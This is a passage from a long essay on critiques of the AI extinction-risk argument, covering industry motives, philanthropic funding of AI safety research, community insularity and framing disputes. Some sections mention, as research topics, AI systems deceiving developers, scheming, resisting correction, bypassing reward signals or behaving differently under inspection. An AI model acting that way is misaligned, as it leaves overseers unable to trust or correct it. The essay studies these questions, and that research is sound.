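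The test of truthfulness matters most for the industry. Sam Altman warned of existential risk while heading OpenAI, whose mission was to build the technology in question and which was lobbying to weaken parts of the European Union's AI law. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause while apparently investing in an AI company of his own. Westerstrand and colleagues also suspect the British government. Its deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, told the United Nations in September 2023 that there was an "expert consensus" on the risk, though many experts disagreed. His government's declared aim was to make Britain a "global AI superpower".

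These examples show that some people who gave the warning had interests that conflicted with it. They don't show that those people were lying, because someone can fear a future system and also think a particular law is badly written. The paper relies on chosen examples, not a sample of public statements. It concedes that it cannot establish what anyone privately believes and that some speakers are probably sincere. Yet it concludes that the analysis indicates the "untruthfulness of the proponents", and a handful of cases cannot support that conclusion.

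Their objection on rightness is that the warning relies on Western legal ideas and on longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a leading moral priority. Meanwhile, the benefits of AI go mainly to rich countries, and low-paid workers in Kenya labelled data for ChatGPT. The complaint about labour is serious, but it concerns how companies build AI and would be just as serious without the warning. The warning also doesn't require longtermism, because extinction would kill everyone now alive, which is bad enough without counting future generations.

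### People with nothing to sell

Many people who make the extinction argument have no product to advertise. Swoboda and colleagues point out that academics, politicians and civil society figures signed the Center for AI Safety's statement alongside the executives. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers. Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher, resigned from Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril", according to the New Statesman (2026). Jacob Coxon, who also resigned from Anthropic, accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives", according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. His resignation also prompted Ball's essay.

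Former employees and academics who warn about extinction risk may have a financial interest in the subject, since the former employees may still own shares and the academics may depend on grants for studying the risk. But it is hard to see why a company would want its researchers to resign and call it reckless, so a coordinated marketing campaign doesn't explain these cases well.

Some advocates also ask for limits that would reduce the industry's income. RNZ's *Why is everyone talking about AI and the end of the world?* (2026) reports that by September 2026 even Anthropic's chief executive wanted AI companies to slow down. A slowdown that applied to everyone would protect whichever company was already ahead, which weakens this request as evidence that the argument doesn't serve the industry. Irving's proposal to pause AI development would not protect any company's revenue from future models.

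The AI industry is divided over the warning. *If you don't think AI can wipe out humanity* (Obeidallah, 2026) describes a 6,500-word manifesto against predictions of doom that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, published in August 2026. Nick Clegg, while he was Meta's president of global affairs, said that AI's current problems deserved full attention. The investor Marc Andreessen rejects the extinction argument altogether. If the warning reliably raised the value of AI companies, all three would have had a financial reason to repeat it. Clegg's remark also shows that a company can benefit from the distraction claim, which holds that talk of extinction draws attention or resources away from present harms. An executive who wants to avoid strict limits on future models can say that present problems come first.

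### Sincere belief and its effects

People who think the argument serves the AI industry can accept all of this and reply that even a sincere warning can attract investors. Ethan Zuckerman, an internet scholar writing in Prospect, criticizes both the people who fear extinction and those who want AI to advance as fast as possible, but he considers both groups sincere.

Ball explains how sincerity and self-interest might combine. He thinks Silicon Valley's leaders cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions ordinary people could not understand, so successfully that they now seem to believe it themselves. On his account, the danger becomes further proof of their genius, and the idea that technical progress is inevitable completes the companies' control of the story. Ball concludes that critics should challenge this framing instead of arguing about probabilities.

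He is right that journalists should ask who is speaking and why. But his own account makes it hard to blame the industry for inventing the story, since he notes that warnings go back years, notably to Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which appeared before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. The mathematician I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion in 1965. Companies may have amplified the argument and profited from it, but they did not create it. Critics also have to consider probabilities, because a 10% risk would deserve attention even if the story came from people with inflated opinions of themselves.

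Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres explain the same overlap differently. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they trace both the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability or more, and the fear of it to one set of ideologies, which they named TESCREAL after its seven members. Transhumanists want to improve human bodies and minds with technology, and Extropians were an early branch of that movement. Singularitarians expect machine intelligence to transform the world abruptly, and Cosmists hope that intelligence will spread through space. Rationalists, a community much influenced by Yudkowsky, try to reason more accurately. The last two members are effective altruism and longtermism.

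Gebru and Torres argue that people who hold these ideas see AGI as a route to either utopia or extinction. Either belief makes building it, or controlling how others build it, seem like the most important task in the world. Their paper traces this outlook to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also a prominent eugenicist. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from the research institute that Gebru founded, summarises their charge that the movement has kept discriminatory attitudes and uses the language of "safety" to evade accountability.

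The view that the extinction argument serves the AI industry helps explain one way a warning about AI can lead people to start an AI company. Some people who feared AGI concluded that the world would be safer if careful developers built it first. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave safety as a reason for their founding. In these cases the argument advertised the industry and also gave talented people a moral reason to join it.

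However, the term TESCREAL is less useful for describing what advocates want. According to Wikipedia's article on the term, Gebru and Torres hold that both "doomers" and "accelerationists" use imagined futures to justify unlimited research and deregulation. That describes some accelerationists well, but not Yudkowsky, whose 2025 book with Nate Soares is called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan asks whether the label is informative at all. It covers both people who want to build superintelligence and people who want to ban it, so it can't be used to distinguish them. Gebru and Torres also claim less than some people who use the term suppose. According to Globaia's digest of their paper, not everyone linked to these ideologies believes all of the views, and many AI workers don't know how close they are to them.

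The eugenic ancestry, if Gebru and Torres have traced it correctly, is a reason to examine whose welfare advocates leave out, but it has no bearing on whether a machine could escape control. The paper's practical advice is closer to the advocates' position than its tone suggests. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols instead of attempting to build AGI, and people who fear extinction often ask for much the same thing.

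### Are the causal steps proven?

If motive doesn't settle the matter, the view depends on whether talk of extinction actually causes the benefits. Swoboda and colleagues examined this by turning the complaints of *Nature*, Gebru and others into a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debate while they argue for regulating themselves, lets companies frame the debate around future risks, and leads politicians to concentrate on future AI.
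2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI does today.

The argument's conclusion follows if its premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues then asked whether each effect exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would lead to distraction.

| Claimed effect | Does it exist? | Did talk of extinction cause it? | Would it distract? |
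|---|---|---|---|
| Hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023 | No evidence. The success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation | Not necessarily. The money could support work on both kinds of risk |
| Executives dominate and ask for self-regulation | Partly. Executives are prominent, but so are others | Probably not. They already had money and influence | It could, but companies in many industries do this |
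| Companies frame debate around future risks | Limited evidence. Google reacted quickly when its image generator embarrassed it in 2024 | Companies seem to use other strategies | Some, if they played down current harms |
| Politicians concentrate on future AI | Apparently not. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk | The same veto suggests otherwise | In principle |

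They judge the distraction claim largely unsupported but allow for some trade-offs. For example, removing bias from training data helps with a present harm but may do nothing to keep a future system under control.

Their scepticism about cause is justified. Investment and talk of extinction both rose after ChatGPT appeared, which could have caused both rises without either affecting the other. Later events also count against a strong effect on investment. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?* says the public largely moved on after the alarm of 2023. Yet El Louadi, who supports the view that the argument serves the industry, gives projected spending on AI research and development of $250 billion for 2025, compared with $52 billion in 2020. If fear of extinction had been the main attraction for investors, a lull in that fear should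 have weakened investment. The comparison is crude, because the technology improved over the same years and El Louadi saw a revival of extinction claims in 2025.

But a lack of evidence for a cause does not show that there is none, and some of the counter-examples are weak. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies usually played down the risks of their products. Those products were already on sale, though, whereas a warning about a future model need not put anyone off today's chatbot. Swoboda and colleagues also cite whistleblowers who complained in 2024 that OpenAI's agreements stopped staff from alerting regulators to safety risks, and take this as a sign that the company wanted less discussion of every kind of harm. The complaint fits equally well with the view that the argument serves the industry, since a company could benefit from speaking vaguely about distant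 dangers while keeping specific failures quiet.

They tested only one part of the view that the extinction argument serves the AI industry, the claim that it distracts from problems such as bias and privacy. The argument could enrich AI companies without taking any attention away from those problems, so refuting the distraction claim would not refute the charge that companies profit from it.

Anthropic's share offering does not show that warnings about AI's dangers attract money. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Appears to Be the First Company to Go Public by Warning*, reported in October that Anthropic was seeking public investors while telling them that its technology could endanger humanity. Evidently the company did not expect the warning to make its shares unsaleable. But American law requires companies to disclose serious risks to people who buy their shares, so the company may have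 included the warning more for legal reasons than for marketing. To show that such warnings do attract money, researchers would have to compare investors who had read them with similar investors who had not.

### Turning the warning against the companies

By 2026 critics of the industry no longer agreed on how to respond to the warning. Some, like Ball, still wanted people to reject it. Others accepted that AI could be catastrophic and treated the companies' own statements as an admission. *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*, published in the left-wing magazine Current Affairs in September 2026, leaves open whether AI will cause extinction but says it clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm. It asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future.

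Within days of the Center for AI Safety's statement, a commentary from UTS (2023), an Australian university, asked whether a company is responsible if its machine spreads defamatory lies, copies artists' work without permission, or causes the extinction of humanity. A rule that holds companies responsible for their products would cover both present and future harms.

In August 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders used the warning in a similar way. In a letter quoted by Obeidallah, he told the heads of three AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". The writer Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, mentions the AI critic Gary Marcus's call to boycott Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products, and suggests that Congress might act next. Newport also says the companies are acting "outside market interest", probably because of an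 unsettling ideology. This explanation is close to Gebru and Torres's, but the opposite of the claim that the warning is good for business.

A critic can use the companies' statements about extinction risk against them without believing those statements. If executives think their products could kill everyone, they are reckless to build them, and if they don't, they are misleading the public. The companies usually reply that a less careful rival would build the technology anyway. That may excuse a single company for continuing, but it is also a reason for governments to restrain all of them at once.

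This change weakens the last step in the mechanism, because the companies gain from the warning only if the investment and influence it brings them outweigh the regulation, lawsuits and lost customers. They may well have gained when people heard it mainly as a claim about powerful technology, but that is less likely once senators and boycott organisers quote it back to them.

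## The view that an organised community shapes the research

The extinction argument could change what researchers study even if AI companies made no money from it. People who hold this view say that a small, well-funded network strongly influences which questions researchers ask about AI. They make no claim about whether the answers are right. They call the network an "epistemic community", meaning people who share standards of evidence and a policy aim, and whom others treat as experts. The network could have this influence even if everyone in it were sincere. Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the community, said in the Overthink podcast interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that most of the people she had interviewed were very earnest.

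### How the community sustains itself

In *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied how the AI safety community forms and keeps itself going. They began in 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was financing effective altruist projects through the FTX Future Fund. In a podcast about the findings, *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024), Ahmed said she had known the community as a tight cluster outside the mainstream when she was a graduate student at Berkeley, and wanted to see what a sudden supply of money would do to it.

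The team studied what the community produces, much as an anthropologist might. They looked at who had received Future Fund grants, the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers adviser with roots in effective altruism, and the books newcomers read, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Princeton CITP, the technology policy centre where Ahmed's co-authors worked, announced a companion project on the daily work of alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

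Ahmed and colleagues describe four practices that hold the community together. The community recruits people through web forums and careers advice. 80,000 Hours, for example, told its readers that extinction risk from AI was important, tractable and neglected, and listed jobs at OpenAI and Anthropic that might reduce it. Forecasting produces numerical estimates of the risk that outsiders can quote, such as Carlsmith's estimate, made at Open Philanthropy, and the AI Impacts surveys, which the same funder has supported. Research papers turn a moral concern into technical problems that an engineer can work on. Prize competitions can steer research at low cost, because everyone who enters works on the sponsor's question but the sponsor pays only the winners.

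Personal ties reinforce all four. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, reads the study as describing close-knit networks that rely on reputation. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a critical article in the AI publication Transformer, gives examples. To join the Alignment Forum, where many safety researchers publish, a newcomer must gain "significant trust" from existing members, and working on alignment professionally is not enough. Paul Christiano, who founded a prominent safety non-profit and became head of safety at a US government centre, is married to a senior AI adviser at the field's main funder. Transformer's sources said people generally handle such conflicts of interest in good faith. But researchers who share offices, friends and funders can easily mistake agreement among themselves for evidence.

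Most academic fields have forums, prizes and job boards, and Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, so they can't say whether AI safety is more closed than AI ethics or the rest of computer science. A second limit is that their own paper also came out of a close circle. It appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday* as Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL, and one of the editors, Jenna Burrell, told Hendrix that the contributors had reviewed one another's work. Her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, called this a "supportive peer review" for papers that had struggled to find a publisher, partly because earlier reviewers found them too negative about the computing community. AI safety researchers similarly say they built their own forums because established venues did not suit their work.

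### The money

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, became the field's first big donor in 2015. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. *A genealogy of AI safety* (2026), a dataset that one person compiled from public records, shows Open Philanthropy's grants for technical safety research rising from about $1 million in 2015 to $81.7 million in 2021. Single grants can distort these figures, as in 2017, when the total jumped to $43.2 million, $30 million of which went to OpenAI.

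The newest figures come from Transformer and from *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026) by Asya, a grant-maker at Coefficient Giving. "Capacity building" means attracting and training people to work on catastrophic risks, now mainly risks from AI.

| Source of money | Amount | Period | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, technical safety | $81.7 million | 2021 | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
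| FTX Future Fund, AI safety | about $32 million | February to August 2022 | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| Coefficient Giving, AI grants | over $205 million | since January 2024 | Transformer |
| Coefficient Giving, capacity-building team only | over $150 million | 2025 | Asya |
| UK AI Security Institute | $159 million | up to June 2026 | *A genealogy of AI safety* |
| Four other public programmes (UK, Canada, US, Australia) | about $150 million | up to June 2026 | *A genealogy of AI safety* |

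The rows overlap, so they can't be added to get a total. Nobody outside Coefficient Giving seems to know what it spends on AI. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a guide for applicants, uses its public grants and could not include a figure for its private ones. If one of Coefficient Giving's three main AI teams gave away $150 million in a single year, the $205 million that Transformer reports probably leaves a lot out.

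This also casts doubt on the claim in *A genealogy of AI safety* that governments overtook philanthropists as funders of the field around 2023. The dataset has about $335 million in grants from all sources between 2024 and June 2026, mostly from governments. It can therefore include little of Coefficient Giving's actual spending, so philanthropy may still be ahead. Government and philanthropic funding are also hard to separate. Ahmed credits the community's philanthropies with having "spun up" about $20 million of grants at the National Science Foundation, a US government agency.

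Either way, these sums are tiny compared with what the industry spends. El Louadi projected $250 billion of spending on AI research and development in 2025, so the capacity-building team spent about 60 cents for every $1,000 of that. Effective altruists have spent orders of magnitude too little to have bought AI research as a whole.

But a funder's influence on a research question depends on its share of the money for that question. Companies spend most of their budgets on building and selling products, and American federal agencies have shown limited interest in alignment, according to Transformer, so most organisations in the field turn to donors who already fear advanced AI. Roytburg and Miller, whose co-authorship data show that safety and ethics researchers rarely work together, also conclude that effective altruism has heavily influenced the direction of AI safety.

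Coefficient Giving has since widened its sources of funding. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025, across all its causes. This change makes it less dependent on one fortune but does less to spread decisions about research, because the additional donors give through the same organisation.

### Students and fellowships

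Ahmed and colleagues begin their paper with an imaginary computer science student. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the online forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and later notices that the same community is influencing how politicians and journalists think about AI.

Asya describes very similar real careers and presents them as successes. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He later won a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports work on AI risk, and paused his doctorate to join a research fellowship called MATS. He then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. Another student received *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord's book on existential risk, when he arrived at Harvard. He later led Harvard's AI safety group and then joined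 OpenAI.

The Washington Post reported on this route in July 2023, with Stanford as a leading example. Ahmed, whose team's research partly inspired the article, told Overthink that the article was about students who start safety groups and through them enter a network of philanthropies, fellowships and boot camps. Some of them end up at AI companies, and she suggested that an alignment researcher there might earn $400,000.

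To try to measure how well this works, Coefficient Giving in 2023 asked 329 people who worked on catastrophic risks, or seemed likely to, to name the four greatest influences on their careers. A quarter named a university group, 20% named 80,000 Hours, and 11% named Yudkowsky's writing. 60% named at least one programme or organisation that its capacity-building team was funding.

The movement and its critics agree here about cause and effect, which is rare, but both have a reason to exaggerate. Coefficient Giving wants its grants to have worked, and Ahmed wants to show that the community is influential. The survey also left out everyone who attended a student group and then did something else. People are also poor judges of what they would have done otherwise. A student already worried about AI would probably have looked for a group to join, and would now remember the group as a major influence.

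Demand for places at MATS has also grown for reasons that no funder controls. Transformer reports that applications rose about twentyfold in three years and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. Coefficient Giving helped pay for the places, but much of the rise in applications must be due to AI itself, since those years followed the release of ChatGPT.

### Do grants decide the topics?

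If funding drives research, grants for a topic should rise before papers do. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds this pattern in AI governance, the study of how to regulate and manage AI. Grants rose from $0.4 million in 2018 to $18.4 million in 2023, ahead of publications.

Interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model, is different. The dataset contains only about $1 million in grants for it, yet the number of papers was about 37 times what that sum would predict. Papers in mechanistic interpretability, its most active branch, rose from roughly 34 in 2020 to 657 in 2025. Direct grants can't have caused that. Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, has blamed the surge on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". He could be right, because the count of direct grants leaves out the salaries Anthropic pays and the trainees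 who choose the subject on a fellowship. Two researchers quoted in Transformer give more mundane reasons, including that students need advisors and funders need grant recipients.

Funding may affect researchers' methods even more than their topics. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a computational paper can cost less than $1,000, while a rigorous study of how people interact with AI can cost hundreds of thousands. A funder who wants quick results will therefore get many experiments on models and few on the people who use them, even if the funder doesn't think people matter less.

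Researchers don't always know whose agenda they are serving. Ahmed told Hendrix that the Future Fund sometimes paid for professors to skip a semester's teaching, and that the professors saw the money as just another grant. When she presented the study at Princeton, the philosopher Molly Crockett asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure like the one for tobacco-funded research. Ahmed answered that there was "a hard opposite", and that she and her colleagues had seen forum posts suggesting that people not mention a project's link to effective altruism. This is a serious complaint, but researchers could easily address it by adding a line that names the funder, so that readers can judge the work for themselves.

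### A critique from within

Two researchers at institutes devoted to existential risk made some of these complaints before ChatGPT. Carla Zoe Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom had founded, and Luke Kemp was at CSER, the Cambridge centre that Price had co-founded. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that their field's methods were not yet fit for purpose and might increase the danger.

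Cremer and Kemp mainly criticised what they call the "techno-utopian approach". Since existential risk includes the loss of humanity's prospects, somebody has to decide which prospects count. In a 2024 version of the paper, they describe the dominant approach as concerned with losing the vast amount of value that a technologically advanced future could contain. That relies on the ethical views of utilitarianism, which aims at the greatest total welfare, transhumanism and longtermism. Most people hold none of these views. Someone who cares more about freedom or equality might not regard a future without industry as a catastrophe, and might think it reasonable to ban a dangerous technology outright. Cremer and Kemp also object that the approach suits the interests of elites who are adding to the risk.

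Their objection matters more for comparisons between risks than for the extinction argument, which doesn't depend on longtermism. A researcher who counts trillions of possible future lives will rank a small chance of extinction above a large chance of a survivable catastrophe, and may fund research accordingly.

Cremer described the paper's reception in a forum post, *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* (2021). She and Kemp had gone through 28 versions and about 20 reviewers, half of whom they chose because they expected them to be sceptical. Many effective altruists helped generously. But senior scholars told the pair privately that criticising the movement's central figures could cost them funding from Open Philanthropy and similar sources, and some of these people tried to stop the paper's publication. She and Kemp lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors". Cremer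 wrote that they did not know whether the fears about funding were justified.

Several funders replied under the post. One said such criticism would not count as a "black mark" in any of his funding decisions, and another said whoever had issued the warnings "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". A third offered to pay for more critiques. Other readers thought the paper was simply weak, because it covered too much and contained more assertion than argument. One of them said funders had a responsibility to limit the reach of wrong and harmful arguments. Other commenters strongly opposed this idea.

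The funders' assurances don't fully answer Cremer. Even if every grant-maker is tolerant, there can be a chilling effect if researchers believe that criticism is dangerous. Some effective altruists thanked the authors privately and asked not to be named. But this is one side's account of a quarrel, and the attempt to stop the paper, which has since appeared in a book, failed. Other critics may still have given up earlier, since they would have left no paper to count.

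Cremer's proposed reforms included breaking up the big funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers, opening up funding decisions and paying for critical work. The community is perhaps less uniform than she feared. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts and found more opposition to the standard views than expected, although many held them. The interviewees disagreed about how AI might go wrong and what to do about it, but this does not show whether they would all have studied the same broad problem without the funding.

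### A code of conduct for safety research

In July 2026 Navaie, of Lancaster University, proposed a written code for AI safety and alignment research. He argues that the field should have higher standards of evidence than ordinary computer science because its job is unusually hard. Most AI researchers show what a system can do on average, whereas safety researchers have to show that a system will not do something terrible, even rarely, and perhaps while it is hiding its behaviour from them.

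As a first check on current practice, Navaie scored ten alignment papers himself.

| What the paper contains | Papers out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A real discussion of limits or remaining risk | 9 |
| Worst-case or adversarial results | 4 |
| Adequate transparency | 1 |
| Complete reporting | 1 |
| Independent verification of the main claim | 0 |

With so few papers, the true rate of independent verification could be as high as 28%. Navaie also has no comparable scores for other areas of computer science, so this field may be no worse than they are. A fuller study, with at least 30 papers and a second scorer, is under way.

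The code has eight principles, which include independent verification and a structured record of what remains uncertain. Journals, funders and laboratories would score research against them on a three-level scale. The code sets four levels of disclosure because some results could help an attacker or expose a company's secrets. In a trial on eight papers, agreement between scores was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. That suggests people can apply the scale consistently, but not that it improves research.

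Navaie expects adoption to be difficult, because a laboratory that is the only one following the code will publish more slowly than its rivals. Coefficient Giving could solve this by making the code a condition of its grants, but it would then be using the concentration of money that worries Ahmed and Cremer. The code also does not address who picks the questions, so a paper could satisfy all eight principles even if researchers chose its subject because a donor was interested in it.

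### Patrons and findings

Defenders of the community can fairly reply that the source of a grant doesn't settle whether a claim is true, and that new fields usually need patrons. AI itself is an example. Ahmed told Overthink that John McCarthy, by his own account, coined the term "artificial intelligence" when he wanted money from the Rockefeller Foundation. Academics long regarded alignment as fringe, so a donor who waited for ordinary funding bodies to take an interest might have waited decades.

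Critics have funders too. Meta, for example, has donated to Brookings. Transformer, which published an article complaining that a tight circle of donors dominates AI safety, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. This is some evidence that Coefficient Giving tolerates criticism, though it may tolerate an article about insularity more easily than one arguing that the whole field is a mistake.

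These replies work well against the charge that the research is false, but less well against the charge that donors chose the subject. Most defenders would admit that donors did, and some, like Asya, are proud of it. A minister who reads fifty papers on AI takeover and five on AI in welfare offices should not conclude that the first problem is ten times as serious, because the ratio may only reflect what people could get grants to study.

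Researchers would need a comparison to show that money had changed findings as well as topics. They could copy the re-examination of the rat livers in the dioxin dispute by giving the same records of model behaviour to judges inside and outside the community, with the authors' names removed. If insiders saw deception much more often, the community's beliefs would be affecting its results. Researchers could isolate the effect of money by following applicants who narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant and comparing what each group later reported on similar tests. A public register of planned experiments would expose results that funded researchers had not published.

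Ahmed and colleagues did not attempt a test of this kind, and the other evidence is circumstantial. One group of researchers quoted by Transformer warns that studies of "scheming" by AI systems come mostly from a small set of overlapping authors who already expect dangerous AI and may over-interpret what they see. They compare the field with research on ape language 50 years ago, when hopeful scientists read too much into the animals' signs. Such bias would come from belief and could occur without any grants. Commercial pressure at OpenAI seems to work in the opposite direction. A former researcher told Transformer that claims about how good AI will be faced "a much, much lower bar" than claims about its downsides.

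Neither account establishes that a grant altered a result. The community can take little comfort from this while the independent checks needed to detect such an effect remain as scarce as they were in Navaie's sample.

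## The view that the dispute is mainly about framing

Some researchers think the AI safety and AI ethics communities are arguing more over words than substance. They also say that presenting extinction as one danger among many would make people more receptive to the subject. The second claim could be true without the first, since a broader framing might persuade more people even if the two communities disagreed deeply.

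In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) studied how people understand AI by interviewing 57 AI professionals and analysing millions of newspaper articles and social media posts. They describe "framing contests", in which groups promote rival frames, and warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote when people default to particular frames.

### Proposals for a truce

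Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early case for this view in 2019, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*. They called the split between "near-term" and "long-term" camps a mistake and asked for more attention to the connections between them. For example, a method that explains why a model rejected a loan application might also help reveal whether a more capable model is deceiving its developers. Their article appeared in a sister journal of *Nature*. Four years later, *Nature*'s editors framed the issue in a much less conciliatory way.

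In 2021 Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas proposed that the two camps work together on selected policies that both support and otherwise keep their distinct perspectives. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had noticed that people can agree on what to do while disagreeing about why. For example, one person might support independent audits of AI systems to catch discrimination, and another to catch deception.

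Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) criticized the public argument about AI as a "cacophony of coded language" from factions that mostly promoted their own views without acknowledging alternatives, and warned that lawmakers might miss the subtext.

Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) argue in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* that the usual labels for AI risks are misleading. "Near-term" is a poor name for bias and inequality because these problems will be around for the foreseeable future, and "long-term" is a poor name for loss of control because it could do serious harm within a decade. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk implies that a discriminatory policing tool is not a safety problem for the people it affects. They also found that both communities worry about competitive pressure and weak accountability, doubt that technology companies take their responsibilities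 seriously, and support many of the same policies. Many people, such as open-source developers and security professionals, fit neither stereotype.

But Bristow and colleagues also list real differences, including one that is a problem for the framing view. Safety researchers generally think continued progress will eventually produce autonomous agents that nobody can control. Ethics researchers generally think the chance of this is negligible in the foreseeable future, if it is possible at all. Better vocabulary would make this disagreement easier to discuss, but it would not change anyone's estimate of that chance. Bristow and colleagues describe the disagreement as arguably a root difference that contributes to disputes about urgency, money, regulation and good faith.

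### What safety researchers write about

The most detailed evidence for a wider framing comes from a review of the literature. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, asked which risks AI safety papers address and what remedies they propose. They searched two large databases of academic work, Web of Science and Scopus, and finished on 1 November 2023. To qualify, a paper had to mention three things in its title, abstract or keywords:

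- AI or machine learning
- a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align"
- a term connected with designing, training, running or retiring a system

The search produced 2,666 papers, and Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh found another 117 by tracing work related to 11 influential papers. They removed papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive, or had lessons for only one narrow application, and read the remaining 383 in full. They added their own keywords to those the papers already had, refined the list as they went, and used it to sort the papers by method and type of risk. The counts below add up to 475, evidently because some papers address more than one risk.

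| Type of risk | Typical problem | Papers | Share of the 475 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and outliers | A classifier fails on mislabelled or corrupted data | 110 | 23.2% |
| Lack of monitoring | Nobody can tell how a model reaches its answers | 72 | 15.2% |
| System misspecification | Developers misunderstand what the system has to do | 66 | 13.9% |
| Lack of control enforcement | An agent's goals differ from people's preferences | 57 | 12.0% |
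| Unsafe exploration | A system does damage while learning by trial and error | 54 | 11.4% |
| Adversarial attack | Someone tampers with inputs or training data | 49 | 10.3% |
| Non-stationary distribution | Conditions change after training | 47 | 9.9% |
| Undesirable behaviour | An agent resists correction or bypasses its reward signal | 20 | 4.2% |

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh put the papers that directly discuss existential risk in the smallest group, undesirable behaviour. They don't count papers on extinction separately, but there must be fewer than 20, or about 5% of the 383, because the group also includes mathematical work on agents that modify their own code. In *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, an essay for policymakers, Kasirzadeh (2025) calls this share "only a very small fraction".

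Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is a natural extension of the work that makes aircraft, medicines and computer networks safe. For example, research on controlling agents under constraints resembles control theory, and defences against adversarial attacks resemble cybersecurity. They argue that presenting the field as a project to prevent extinction may exclude researchers who work on safety for other reasons, mislead the public about what the field does, and provoke resistance to safety measures from people who reject the extinction argument. They do not want research on existential risk to stop.

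Kasirzadeh also sees political advantages. Lawmakers could regulate failures they can observe without deciding whether superintelligence is possible, and companies would have to meet measurable standards instead of writing speculative pledges. She recommends compulsory tests for systems in critical uses and a confidential database of near misses like the one in aviation.

The review shows that a large body of safety research has little to do with extinction. It is a weaker guide to the whole field, because the result depends heavily on the search. The word "robust" brings in many papers on noisy data, which form the largest group, and a researcher worried about extinction might not count these as AI safety. No search term referred to extinction or existential risk. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh also acknowledge that they left out online forums and most preprints, where much of the work on extinction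 appears. The review is also old for such a fast-growing field. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts far more papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2025 alone than there are in the whole review.

The count also depends on which papers are considered to deal with extinction. A paper on agents whose goals differ from people's preferences addresses a central step in the extinction argument even if it never mentions extinction. The two groups closest to that argument, lack of control enforcement and undesirable behaviour, together make up 16% of the total.

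Kasirzadeh answers the objection that today's fixes won't work on superintelligence by pointing out that aircraft inspection improved over decades as engineers learned from failures. Learning this way requires that people survive the failures and can investigate them. Those who accept the extinction argument believe the decisive failure would be permanent, so they will think that learning from accidents is the wrong model for that case, however well it works for others. Safety researchers also have to allow for a system that might behave differently when it is being inspected, which an aircraft doesn't do.

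### Which messages move people

If a broad framing wins a better hearing, people should respond to it more strongly. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested this on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages about AI, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. The researchers wanted to find out which messages would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

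Messages about jobs were the most persuasive, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had a modest effect, while respondents more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive. Existential risk came last overall. The abstract says it was the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked last or second-to-last in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

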